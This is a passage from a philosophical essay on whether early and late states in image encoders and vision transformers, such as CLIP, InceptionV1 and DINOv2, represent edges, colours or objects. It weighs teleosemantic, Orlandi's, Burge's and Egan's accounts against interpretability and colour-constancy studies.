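On *structural correspondence* accounts, content depends partly on whether relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Williams, who examines such accounts for language models, warns that correspondences are easy to find. Distances among a frog's neural states might match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches prey. So the system must also exploit the correspondence. This means that later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and success at the system's task must depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

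The fifteen detectors' preferred angles form a circle, which matches the possible angles of both a frequency change and an edge. One unit in the next layer responds to a frequency change across a vertical line in much the same way whichever side has the fine texture, so rotating the pattern by 180 degrees barely changes its response. This fits edges better than frequency changes, because a change from fine to smooth texture has a direction that a 180-degree rotation reverses, while the line where two objects meet stays the same. However, a unit that was insensitive to the direction of a frequency change would respond the same way.

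To test the second condition, Williams suggests altering the detectors' activity to match either the true edges of objects or the changes of frequency more closely, and comparing how much each alteration improves the network's accuracy. He finds a partial precedent in a study of language models by Chen and colleagues, in which moving a city's internal coordinates away from its real location made the models worse at naming its country. But the researchers tested only the match with geography, not rival matches, such as with how often words occur together.

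### What does matching pictures with captions reward?

InceptionV1 learned from category labels, but many multimodal models use encoders that learned from captions. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. During training, an image encoder turns each of N pictures into a vector u, and a text encoder turns each of their N captions into a vector v. All the vectors have length 1. The loss for picture i is

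Lᵢ = −log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ]

Here uᵢ·vᵢ is the similarity between the picture and its own caption, the sum runs over all N captions, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way. Training minimises the average of the two terms, which is called a *contrastive* objective.

Suppose there are only two captions. If the similarity divided by τ is 3 for the right caption and 1 for the wrong one, the fraction is e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If both values are 2, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to about 0.69.

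The objective rewards an encoder for picking up anything in a picture that helps to distinguish its caption from the others. The colour of a chair doesn't help to tell "my cat" from "my dog", but it helps a great deal to tell "cat on a red chair" from "cat on a blue chair". A watermark, a style of photography or a printed word can also help. The loss depends only on the pixels and the text, so an invented scene with the same pixels and captions as a real one would produce the same loss.

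### Does a picture put a model in touch with the world?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the vectors inside an AI system could refer to things in the world without a person to interpret them. On their account, an internal state refers to a thing only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions. Evolution selected them for detecting edges in the scene, so they misrepresent the scene when the Kanizsa triangle illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there.

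Language models trained only on text can meet the first condition, because people who write about cats have usually encountered cats, or other people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument that models can meet the second is that developers later reward true answers over false ones, which favours internal states that help the model get facts about the world right. They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. In a study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers trained a model on lists of Othello moves. Probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and changing those activations changed which moves the model predicted.

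Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP meets the second condition. The pictures it was trained on carry information about the world, since people photographed real scenes, but training rewarded CLIP only for matching pictures with captions, and they find no clear standard of success beyond that. They think models such as Flamingo, which connect an image encoder to an existing language model whose weights stay fixed, may inherit reference to the world from the language model, but that the connection to the encoder adds none. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) similarly argues that a linear mapping between picture vectors and text vectors shows only a resemblance in structure, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

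This conclusion doesn't extend to every multimodal model, since some developers, such as the Qwen Team, train all the parts together. If developers also reward a model for describing photographs accurately, and use that reward to update the encoder's weights, the argument about true answers should apply to the encoder too.

It's also not obvious why CLIP should do worse than the Othello model at representing things in the world. The Othello model was trained only to predict moves, but tracking the board helped it do that. Similarly, photographs of cats tend to have captions about cats, so tracking cats helps an encoder match photographs to captions. One possible difference is that the rules of Othello leave few ways to predict moves without tracking the board, whereas an encoder can match many captions in other ways, such as by reading words in the picture.

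### An apple labelled "iPod"

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units late in a CLIP image encoder that respond to one subject in several forms. One responds to spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to the written word "spider". When the team stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

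CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors for captions such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". A small difference in similarity can make the model nearly certain. CLIP multiplies the similarities by 1/τ, which its developers capped at 100. At that value, with only these two captions, a similarity 0.06 higher for "iPod" gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%. The model's near-certainty therefore doesn't show that the picture's vector contains little information about the apple.

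If the vector represents an iPod in front of the camera, it is wrong. If it represents only which captions are likely to go with the picture, it may be right, because pictures on the web that show the word "iPod" probably do have captions about iPods. The standard that makes the answer a mistake comes from the person who asked what the object was. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's doubts about CLIP, but training may still have given some of CLIP's states the function of tracking objects. A state that tracks apples could work correctly while another that responds to written words has more influence on the result.

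Later studies suggest that CLIP keeps information about written words partly separate from other visual information. In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) found linear projections of its image vectors that isolate or remove the ability to recognise spelling. Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that particular attention heads in the later layers carry information about written words. Disabling those heads improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 19.6% and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%.

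These results make it harder for asymmetric dependence to give the Spider-Man unit a single content. If pictures and words reach the unit by separate routes, researchers could block either route and leave the other working. Neither cause would then depend on the other, so the unit would represent "Spider-Man or the word 'spider'". A broader content, such as "something to do with Spider-Man", removes the "or", but the unit would then not distinguish the hero from his name, although components earlier on each route may still do so.

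### Does gradient descent select?

Teleological theories apply to networks only if training is a kind of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* allows for natural selection or "some other similar process", which leaves open how similar it has to be. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training qualifies, because a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss.

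In gradient descent, the usual training method, each weight changes by a small amount. Leaving aside the step that sets negative activations to zero, the change in a weight from an earlier unit is

Δw = −η (∂L/∂a) x

where x is the earlier unit's activity, a is the activity of the unit that receives it, η is the step size, and ∂L/∂a measures how the loss would change if a were slightly higher. If more activity would reduce the loss, ∂L/∂a is negative and a weight from an active earlier unit grows.

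Natural selection works on variants that arise whether or not they will be useful, and some leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent usually changes a single network, and the changes are not random. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) acknowledges this objection but compares training to selective breeding, in which breeders also control the variation. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead finds the variation in the random starting weights, where training strengthens the useful patterns.

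Neither comparison is exact. A breeder keeps dogs that have already herded well, whereas a gradient indicates which weight changes would help before they are made. But the formula connects a unit's effects with whether it persists. A high-low frequency detector keeps its weights through later training because changing them would, on the whole, increase the loss. If a function is an effect that explains why something persists, gradient descent can produce functions. Shea includes learning from feedback among the processes that produce them. Someone who thinks that functions require competition among reproducing variants will disagree that gradient descent can produce them.

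Even if training does select, we still need to know what it selected a unit for. This is easier to study in networks than in toads, because researchers can rerun the training and record what happens. A rough measure of how much a unit's activity helps on one picture is −a(∂L/∂a), where a is the unit's activity and L is the training loss. Averaging this separately over firings at the edges of objects and firings elsewhere would show which kind of response training rewarded. If firings at watermarks contributed nothing, the case for "edge of an object" would be stronger. The measure still couldn't separate an edge from the change of frequency it causes in the same picture, so Fodor's complaint would still apply.

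A theory based on history also implies that identical networks can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a language model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. Both models would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained one would refer to nothing until further training gave its states a function. If the same is true of image encoders, no probe or swap could reveal the difference, and researchers would need to know how a network got its weights before they could say what its states represent.

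### Training on the results of actions

Florin Cojocariu (2026) raises a different objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals, which natural selection tested on feeding and escaping. Training tests language models on whether their words are adequate, and Cojocariu argues that the models' connection to the world therefore belongs to the people who judge the words. The objection seems to extend to CLIP's captions, which people also wrote. It is weaker for the pictures, because a camera records the shape of a chair whether or not anyone describes it. Cojocariu would probably not accept this reply, since he thinks grounding is an achievement of organisms that experience the world.

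In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat that a model that receives pixels still needs the right learning history if it is to represent more than patterns among them. They now consider vision-language-action models, which control robots, stronger candidates for representing things in the world. These models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from pictures, instructions, the robot's bodily state and records of its movements. The two philosophers say that training preserves some of the models' internal states because those states help the system choose actions that change the world as intended.

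How well this works depends on the training. RT-2 and OpenVLA, two earlier models that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, learned to control robots by predicting the actions in recorded demonstrations. Their loss measured whether the predicted movement matched the recorded one, not whether the robot picked up the cup. If matching captions gives CLIP's states no function beyond matching, it's unclear why matching recorded movements should give these models' states any further function. Training that rewards a robot only when the cup leaves the table would avoid this difficulty, because the robot would get no reward when its encoder confused a picture of a cup with a real one.

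In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how such systems differ from a simple industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller represents temperature in a minimal way, since they don't think representational content requires a mind.

They also suggest that what a state represents need not match a human concept. A network may track whatever distinctions helped it in training, and we may have no word for them. The high-low frequency detectors, for example, could represent a change of frequency of the kind that usually occurs where something in focus ends. Responding to a watermark would then be an error. So would responding to the join between the MP3 player's metal and its screen if both were in focus, although that response would not be an error if the detectors represented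 either a change of frequency or the edge of a surface.

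## Are early image-processing stages representations or only machinery?

Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about the early stages of vision long before vision transformers existed. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described seeing as a series of representations, each computed from the one before. The first records the intensity of light at each point in the image. From this, the visual system works out where the intensity changes sharply, then how far away the visible surfaces are and how they slant. The last is a three-dimensional model of the objects, which stays the same as the viewer moves.

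Marr and Ellen Hildreth also proposed that the visual system finds edges by blurring the image slightly and looking for places where the second derivative of the intensity changes sign. For a row of six pixels with intensities 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8, we can skip the blurring and estimate the second derivative at each of the four inner pixels by adding its two neighbours and subtracting twice its own value. This gives 0, 6, −6 and 0, so the sign changes between the third and fourth pixels, where the intensity jumps. The results are the same whether a chair ends there or a shadow begins. Orlandi notes in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* that Marr and Hildreth knew such a jump could also come from a crack or a change of colour.

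Marr nevertheless called this stage a representation, and researchers who say that a network's early layers "represent edges" use the word in much the same way. The philosopher Nico Orlandi thinks this use of the word is mistaken for eyes and brains, and probably for networks too.

### Does vision use representations or only produce them?

In *The Innocent Eye* (2014), Orlandi argues that vision produces representations without using any along the way. When you see a chair, your experience represents the chair and can be wrong about it. On this view, the states that lead up to the experience only pass on the effects of light.

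The argument depends on a demanding notion of representation. In an earlier paper, *Are sensory properties represented in perceptual experience?* (2010), Orlandi sets two minimal conditions. A state must be able to occur when the thing it is about is absent, and it must be available for a range of tasks, such as forming beliefs, guiding movement and learning. Later work calls the first condition *decoupling*, or detachment from the stimulus. A GPS is mildly decoupled, because the driver turns where its map shows a turn, even though the device stays in contact with the city throughout.

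Orlandi thinks that early visual states meet neither condition. A cell that responds to a jump in brightness does so only while the jump is on the retina. Its activity only triggers the next stage of processing and doesn't by itself guide actions such as reaching for a cup. Orlandi therefore compares such states to the magnetic particles that some bacteria use to sense direction, and to immune cells that respond to damaged skin.

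Vision seems to make assumptions. For example, a disk that is lighter at the top usually looks like a bump, not a hollow, which makes sense if the light comes from above. Psychologists in Marr's tradition say that the visual system assumes overhead light and infers a bump. Orlandi replies that light has usually come from above, and that this history has left the brain with a *bias*, a connection that makes one state likely to follow another. Michael Rescorla, who reviewed *The Innocent Eye* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests on Orlandi's behalf that an optical smoke detector is similar, since it works because smoke deflects light, and saying that it represents this fact explains nothing more.

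Orlandi extends the argument to artificial networks. Training on many pictures of faces adjusts a network's connections until the network signals a face when one is present. The lower- and middle-level units can then count as causal intermediaries and the connections as biases, with no representations before the output.

Rescorla objects that people's biases change in orderly ways. Experimenters have shifted people's assumption that light comes from overhead by exposing them to surroundings lit from another direction. If the visual system encodes a probability for each direction of light, we can explain why this exposure shifts the assumption. Saying that the wiring changed doesn't explain why it changed in that way. This objection is weaker for artificial networks, because the gradient descent rule gives the effect of each training picture on each weight.

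### Rods, cones and Polger's reply

The philosopher Thomas Polger shares much of Orlandi's view of vision science but thinks Orlandi's argument about representation fails. For Orlandi, a state can count as a representation if it lets the visual system treat something as stable while the stimulation keeps changing. Polger points out that rods and cones, the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, already do something like this. They don't respond to every photon, but add up and average the light over time, and they respond alike to many combinations of wavelength and intensity. If ignoring variation is enough for representation, then representation begins in the rods and cones.

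A filter that averages four pixels gives 25 whether their values are 10, 20, 30 and 40 or the same numbers in reverse order. The filter ignores a change in the picture, but hardly anyone would call this perception. If ignoring such a change were enough, perception in a network would begin with the first multiplication.

Orlandi can exclude rods and cones by requiring that a representation be available to the system as a whole. Polger answers that this assumes a high standard for representation without arguing for it. The requirement may suit experiences and beliefs, but people who say that early vision involves representations mean something simpler. Dretske's theory, for instance, starts with states that have the function of indicating something and can fail at it, and builds richer representations from them. On such a theory, we should expect representation at the edges of the visual system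 to require little. A state can both track something and represent it, and the task is to say which tracking states do both.

Orlandi argues that we don't need early representations because a description of what each state does is enough. Polger replies that a mechanistic explanation doesn't make a representational one illegitimate. He would ask whether attributing content to early vision is fruitful, even if it isn't necessary. It might help explain how the biases arose, or what human vision has in common with that of animals whose eyes and brains are built differently. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 and in vision transformers are a possible parallel, because "responds to curves" describes what they share better than two lists of weights would. Egan would call any content about the world in such a description a gloss on the computation.

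Availability is also a poor guide to which stages are early, because it depends on how a multimodal model is designed. Qwen3-VL passes on vectors from inside its encoder as well as the final output, so the language model can use those intermediate states for many kinds of question. In a model that passes on only the encoder's final output, the same states would be available only to the next layer. Orlandi could accept that they are representations in the first model and not in the second, but then their position in the sequence from pixels to objects doesn't determine whether they are representations.

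### A missing blue disk

Mole and Zhao (2015), in *Vision and abstraction*, accept Orlandi's notion of representation for the sake of argument and try to show that vision uses representations anyway. Their main evidence is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 56 students watched 400 displays of coloured disks. For half the students, the colours followed strict rules, so that a red disk, for instance, always had a blue one immediately to its right. After a break of about two minutes, a single disk flashed for a tenth of a second, and three seconds later the students clicked where it had been. Those who had seen the paired colours showed no awareness of the rule, but they placed a lone red disk slightly further to the right than the others did, towards where the blue disk would have been.

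The stored information was about something absent, blue disks that had been off the screen for minutes. It was also about an arrangement that had appeared in many parts of the screen, so no single pattern of light on the retina corresponded to it. Mole and Zhao conclude that the state carrying this information is a representation by Orlandi's own standards.

Mole and Zhao still have to show that the information affected what the students saw, and not just what they remembered or where they clicked. They cite a study by Peter Kok and colleagues in which 24 people judged the direction of moving dots after hearing a tone. The tone's pitch predicted the direction, though almost none of the participants noticed. The tone shifted their judgements, and brain scans showed its influence in the earliest areas of the visual cortex. Mole and Zhao think the coloured disks probably had a similar effect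 on vision, but they call their conclusion provisional.

Orlandi can reply that seeing hundreds of red and blue pairs may have strengthened a connection between the responses to the two colours, which is what Orlandi means by a bias. Such a connection would carry information about absent disks. Every weight in a trained network likewise carries information about the absent training pictures that shaped it, but few people would say that every weight represents those pictures. Mole and Zhao's argument requires an active state that stands for the missing blue disk, and the experiment doesn't show that there was one.

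Researchers could look for such a state in a network. After training a model on paired disks, they could show it a lone red disk and probe the empty patch to its right for "blue". If they found it, they could erase it and check whether the model's estimate of the red disk's position moved back. The result from Kok's group doesn't transfer easily to multimodal models, because most image encoders process the picture without any input from the text, so nothing equivalent to the tone can reach their early layers.

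### Burge's criterion

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) proposes a more specific test than ignoring variation. Burge holds that *perceptual constancy*, the ability to track a property while the stimulation it causes varies, is both necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation, and that anything less is only sensory registration. Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* illustrates constancy with a square table. As you walk round it, its image on your retina takes on many shapes, and a differently shaped table could have produced any one of them, yet you see one table with one shape. According to Burge, automatic processes in the visual system favour the most likely cause in the kind of environment the animal normally lives in. In abnormal conditions they can settle on the wrong cause, and the animal then misperceives.

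Lightness is a simple example. The light a surface sends to a camera is its reflectance multiplied by the illumination. A pale chair that reflects 80% of the light, in a dim room with an illumination of 50, sends 40 units. A dark chair that reflects 40%, in a bright room with an illumination of 100, also sends 40. A unit that responds only to the brightness of the chair's patch responds the same way to both. If the wall behind each chair reflects 50%, it sends 25 units in the dim room and 50 in the bright one. A unit that divides the chair's brightness by the wall's gives 1.6 for the pale chair and 0.8 for the dark one, whatever the illumination.

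The ratio unit responds the same way to a surface under different lights, and responds differently to different surfaces that send the same light. Rods and cones don't do the second, because they respond alike to the two chairs. So Orlandi's side can use constancy to answer Polger without requiring that a state be available to the whole system.

Constancy doesn't settle whether the content is distal. The ratio unit's content could be "this surface is pale", but it could also be "this region of the image is 1.6 times as bright as its surroundings". If the wall were repainted, the unit's response would change although the chair had not. The new response would be an error on the first reading and correct on the second. Constancy rules out the simplest proximal content, the brightness of one region, but not more complicated ones such as a brightness ratio.

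### Objections to Burge

Adams and Maher doubt that it matters whether a state tracks something near or far away. They argue that shivering has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature but can occur without one, so a mere sensory response can also misfire. Burge would say that only constancy separates appearance from reality. Adams and Maher answer that the image on the retina is as real as the table, so telling them apart is distinguishing between two real things. They add that a ball casts a round image from every side, so requiring constancy would have the odd result that we represent cubes but not balls.

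The ball example is not very persuasive, because the ball's image still changes in size and shading as the viewer and the light move. The point about shivering is stronger. If a state whose function concerns the body doesn't have accuracy conditions just because that function can fail, we need a reason to think that a state whose function concerns a table does.

Adams and Maher also object that constancy is imperfect and that the mechanism can't correct itself. Judgements of size, for example, drift predictably towards the size of the retinal image. They compare the mechanism to a window that ought to be shut, because the standard comes from outside it and any correction must too. They think a constancy mechanism may contribute to genuine representation if it belongs to a larger system that can respond to its own errors. Vervet monkeys might be such a system if adults punish infants for false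 alarm calls, but the evidence for this is uncertain.

Like the window, an image encoder with fixed weights doesn't change in response to errors. Errors did change it during training, but developers chose what counted as an error. This standard therefore counts against the encoder's last layer as much as its first. We may be able to use it to judge whether the whole system represents anything, but not to find where in the encoder representation begins.

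Burge defends his view by appealing to science. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, he says that the psychology of perception explains how we see accurately and when we fall into illusions. He adds that biological function can't replace such explanations, because a perceptual state's job is "to get something right, not to get something done". Springle argues in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* that this appeal fails to show that perceptual states must have accuracy conditions, although it may support some other account of representation.

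### A test of colour constancy in networks

In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify the surface colour of an object floating in a computer-generated room. There were 1,600 possible surfaces and nearly 280 kinds of natural light. Changing the light often shifted an object's colour in the image by more than the difference between neighbouring surfaces, so the object's own pixels were not enough to identify its surface. The team trained ten small five-layer networks on these images, and ten more of the same design on images lit by a single light.

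They then tested all the networks under four new lights. Two were yellowish and bluish, like variations in daylight, and two were reddish and greenish, unlike anything in training. The team measured constancy with an index:

index = 1 − (error in the chosen colour) / (shift caused by the light)

If the light shifts a surface's colour by 10 units and the network's answer is 2 units off, the index is 0.8. A network that doesn't correct for the light scores about 0.

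The networks trained under varied light had a median accuracy of 80%, and those trained under one light had a median of zero. Even in the first group, constancy was partial, with an average index of 0.86 under yellow light and 0.64 under red. It also depended on the surroundings, since median accuracy fell to zero when the team lit the object with one light and showed the room under another. The ratio unit would behave the same way if someone repainted the wall. On Burge's account, this failure is misrepresentation caused by abnormal conditions, and the team expected people to fail too.

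To find out where constancy arose, the team trained a linear probe on each of the five layers. The index rose almost steadily from the first layer to the last. When the room lacked the six coloured patches that normally hung on its back wall, the index rose more slowly after the second layer, so the later layers apparently made more use of the patches.

Each probe used every unit in its layer, including those responding to the background. The results therefore show how easily surface colour could be read from the layer as a whole, not whether any one unit kept the same activity under different lights. The networks were also trained on labels that named the right surface, which rewarded constancy directly. CLIP's captions do this less consistently. They may describe a chair as red both at noon and at dusk, which would reward some constancy, but many don't mention colour.

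Green notes in *Structure Constancy* that Burge's phrase "as the same" is ambiguous. On the weaker reading, a system attributes the same colour to a surface on each encounter. On the stronger reading, it also represents that the colour has stayed the same. The task did not require the networks to compare two images, and they showed constancy only in the weaker sense.

### An edge filter, a frequency detector and Spider-Man

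We can apply the same test to components at different depths. For example, a filter might subtract the left pixel's brightness from the right pixel's. If the two pixels are 20 and 60, the result is 40. Adding 10 to both leaves the result unchanged, so some variation doesn't affect the filter. But doubling the light gives 40 and 120, and the result becomes 80. The filter also responds to shadows.

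| Component | Variation it ignores | Property it might track | Does it show constancy for that property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter | An equal increase in brightness everywhere | The border of a surface | No. Its response grows with the light, and a shadow also triggers it |
| High-low frequency detector | The orientation of the texture on each side | The outline of an object | No. It loses its cue when the background comes into focus |
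| Late layers in Flachot's networks | Much of the change in the light | The colour of a surface | Largely, if the object and the room share the same light |
| CLIP's Spider-Man unit | Whether it gets a photograph, a drawing or a word | Spider-Man's presence in the scene | Not as it stands. The word "spider" is enough |

The Spider-Man unit ignores far more variation than the edge filter, but this doesn't amount to constancy. The unit might track a topic, which isn't a property of an object whose appearance changes with viewing angle. A unit deeper in the network therefore won't necessarily do better on Burge's test.

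Orlandi's decoupling test, which requires that a representation be able to operate after its stimulus has gone, is harder to apply. An image encoder normally has no memory of earlier pictures, so the current pixels determine all its activity, from the edge filters to the last layer. Nothing in the encoder would pass the test. The states that the language model stores and reuses while it generates its answer come closer to passing.

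A milder version of decoupling requires only that a state can stand for something that isn't there. Orlandi says seeing a bump in a flat drawing meets this condition, because nothing in the drawing is convex. An edge filter that responds to a shadow would also meet it if the filter represented the edges of objects (distal content), but not if it represented changes in brightness in the image (proximal content). We have to know what the filter represents before we can apply this condition, so we can't use it to decide whether the filter represents anything.

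A more useful test would use hidden objects. Researchers could show a model a cat partly behind a chair and probe the patches that cover the hidden part. If those patches carried information about the cat's shape, and the model used it to estimate how far the cat extended, the patches' internal state would be about something not visible there. An edge filter couldn't do this, because its output depends only on the pixels it covers.

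### Tokens that lose their place

Some states in vision transformers play an important part in processing but carry little information about their own part of the picture. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports such states in several models, including the largest version of DINOv2. Most of the output vectors in that version had lengths between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, usually on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

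The team trained linear probes on ordinary and outlier vectors. The probes identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from ordinary vectors and 22.8% from outliers, and the average error in distance was more than six times as large for outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they carried more information about the whole image. A probe could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from a single outlier, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary vector. On ImageNet's general categories, the accuracies were much closer, at 69.0% and 65.8%.

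Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model detects patches with little useful content and reuses their vectors as working space. They compare these vectors to a computer's registers, which hold intermediate results. When they trained models with a few extra tokens that didn't correspond to any patch, the outliers disappeared from the image patches.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers in a CLIP-style encoder to fewer than ten units. Copying these units' highest activation to chosen positions, and setting the units to zero elsewhere, could move the outliers anywhere, even into the shape of a heart. Setting the units to zero everywhere reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, while moving the outliers to one extra token outside the image left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. So the model needs the outliers somewhere,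 but not in any particular place.

The probes suggest that an outlier on a patch of blank wall carries information about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture, rather than representing the wall. This could help explain why some of the most influential tokens in the study of the lady with the blue shirt lay outside the object.

Even so, it isn't clear that the outliers represent the aircraft for the model. By Harding's criteria, the probes establish Information but not Use. The lost accuracy could have another cause, since other researchers have found very large activations in vision transformers that bias attention in the same way whatever the picture shows. To separate the two roles, researchers could take the outliers from a photograph of a fighter jet and insert them while the model processes a photograph of an airliner. If the model then classified the airliner as a fighter, it would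 be using the information they carry about the aircraft. If the swap had no effect but removing the outliers still lowered accuracy, they would be closer to machinery.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the function of the units that create the outliers may not relate to any feature of the image. In their experiments, the units had the same effect on patches the researchers chose at random. If the units do respond to redundant patches, their content might be "nothing new here", and they would be wrong when they fired on a patch with an important detail.

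Comparisons between models depend on how researchers define an outlier. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers, whereas Darcet and colleagues used a fixed length cutoff for DINOv2. A fixed percentage makes different models easier to compare, but every model will then have outliers, even if its longest vectors are otherwise ordinary.

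### Is there a line between the stages?

Some changes inside an encoder are abrupt, such as the outliers that appeared after a single step in layer 6 of the encoder Jiang and colleagues studied. But this marks a change in how the network uses its space, and there is no reason to think representation starts there. The property Burge cares about developed gradually in Flachot's networks, and even at the end it was stronger under some lights than others. Any minimum score for representation would be arbitrary, and a network could reach it under yellow light but not under red.

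Burge could reply that a poor constancy is still a constancy, just as a short-sighted person still sees. The line would then be sharp in principle, and would fall wherever a network first does anything to separate a surface from the light on it, which could be very early. In Flachot's networks, the probe on the first layer already had some success, though a probe with access to the whole image may have done some of the separating itself.

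Different properties may also become stable at different depths. A network could separate surface colour from lighting in an early layer and recognise a chair from any angle only in a late one. In a transformer, a single layer can contain both kinds of state, because each layer adds its results to the vectors it receives. A late vector may therefore still carry the brightness of a patch along one direction, which would fail Burge's test, and the colour of the chair along another, which would pass it.

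## Does content explain anything that the computation does not?

Participants in the dispute over early vision assume that it matters whether a state represents a patch's brightness or the colour of a chair. The philosopher Frances Egan thinks we can explain how a system sees without settling that question. Her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) develops a view she had defended for more than a decade. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she summarises it in three claims: no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it represents; the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none; and whenever people assign content to a state, they do so for some practical purpose.

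Egan is a realist about vehicles, and she allows that patterns of activation in a neural network can be vehicles if they help produce the ability a researcher wants to explain. She is sceptical only about the content they are supposed to have.

### The same arithmetic on light and sound

Egan's main example is the edge-finding filter in Marr's theory of vision. It computes a function called the *Laplacian of a Gaussian*:

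∇²(G * I)

Here I is the intensity of light at each point in the image, G * I is the image after blurring with a bell-shaped set of weights, and ∇² adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Without blurring, the same estimate of the second derivative as before gives 0, 40, −40 and 0 for intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. The change of sign between the third and fourth pixels marks the edge. The image is blurred first because a stray 12 among the 10s would otherwise also produce changes of sign.

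Nothing in this calculation refers to light. The same six numbers could come from several sources.

| What the numbers record | What the change of sign marks |
|---|---|
| Brightness along a row from a dark chair to a white wall | Where the chair ends |
| Brightness along a row that leaves a shadow | Where the shadow ends |
| Loudness at six successive moments | When a sound begins |

Egan argues that the filter would compute the same function in an auditory system, or on a planet where light behaved differently. Its content would change while the mechanism stayed the same, so the content isn't essential to the mechanism.

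Her *theory proper* includes the function, the steps and structures that compute it, and general facts about the environment. For example, a sharp change in intensity that appears at several levels of blur usually has a physical cause, such as the boundary of an object or a change in the lighting. She thinks the theory proper is enough to explain how the filter helps an animal see. She calls "It represents edges" a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the mathematics to what we wanted to explain, which was how the animal sees its surroundings.

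In one of her thought experiments, a mechanism that tracks edges on Earth has an exact duplicate on another planet, where it tracks shadows, which helps animals there to see. A textbook author who wants to sell the same book on both planets writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there wanted to know how they see edges. The new label is scientifically acceptable, but it suits those readers less well.

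### Does indeterminacy make content a matter of choice?

Egan also argues that nothing in nature determines a single content for the filter. Changes in depth, in the slant of a surface, in its reflectance or in the light falling on it can all activate the filter. A theorist may call all of these edges, or may find them too varied and say that the filter represents a sudden change in the image. The same problem arises for the toad's prey-detecting cells, and Egan resolves it by asking what the theorist is trying to explain. A theorist describing the toad's place in its environment can say that the cells represent flies, while one describing how its visual system works can say that they represent small dark moving things.

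She thinks a label has to match what the system's states track. For example, a theorist who interprets the states as representing stock prices would have to show that they track the market. But several labels may pass that test, and the choice between them then depends on the theorist's purpose.

Orlandi (2026) finds this argument unpersuasive in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of the book. That we can't say exactly what the toad's cells represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. A label's plausibility depends on how the mechanism works, which system it belongs to and that system's environment. Orlandi denies that early vision uses representations, but can still consistently reject Egan's argument, because rejecting it doesn't require accepting that edge filters have content.

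I think Orlandi is right that indeterminacy alone doesn't make content a matter of choice, because it might only make content vague. If the evidence excludes "stock price" but not "edge of a surface" or "edge of an object", a realist can say the state represents something in that range. Egan can reply that a range is not enough to classify a particular response as a mistake. When the filter responds to the join between two materials on one object, it is right if it represents the edge of a surface but wrong if it represents the edge of an object.

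Orlandi also objects to the example of sound. Egan assumes that the visual filter and its auditory twin are in the same kind of state, but someone who classifies states by their purpose would disagree. An aneroid barometer, which measures air pressure with a small sealed capsule, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Egan could use the same example to show that one mechanism can have different contents in different settings. The barometer can be correctly described by its mechanism or by its purpose, so the example doesn't decide which of the two a science of vision should use to classify states.

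Orlandi's remaining question is why the mathematical description fits the system so well. A realist can answer that the system really computes with states that have content, but for a filter with weights of 1, −2 and 1, the weights explain why second differences predict its output. Content becomes relevant only when we ask why computing second differences helps anyone to see. Egan answers that question with facts about where sharp changes of light usually occur, so a realist has to show that those facts don't fully explain this.

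### Two kinds of face cell

The most detailed attempt to show this comes from neuroscience. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's two conditions for including content in the theory proper. Scientists must classify states partly by their content, and something other than the scientists' convenience must determine that content. Heemskerk argues that a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both.

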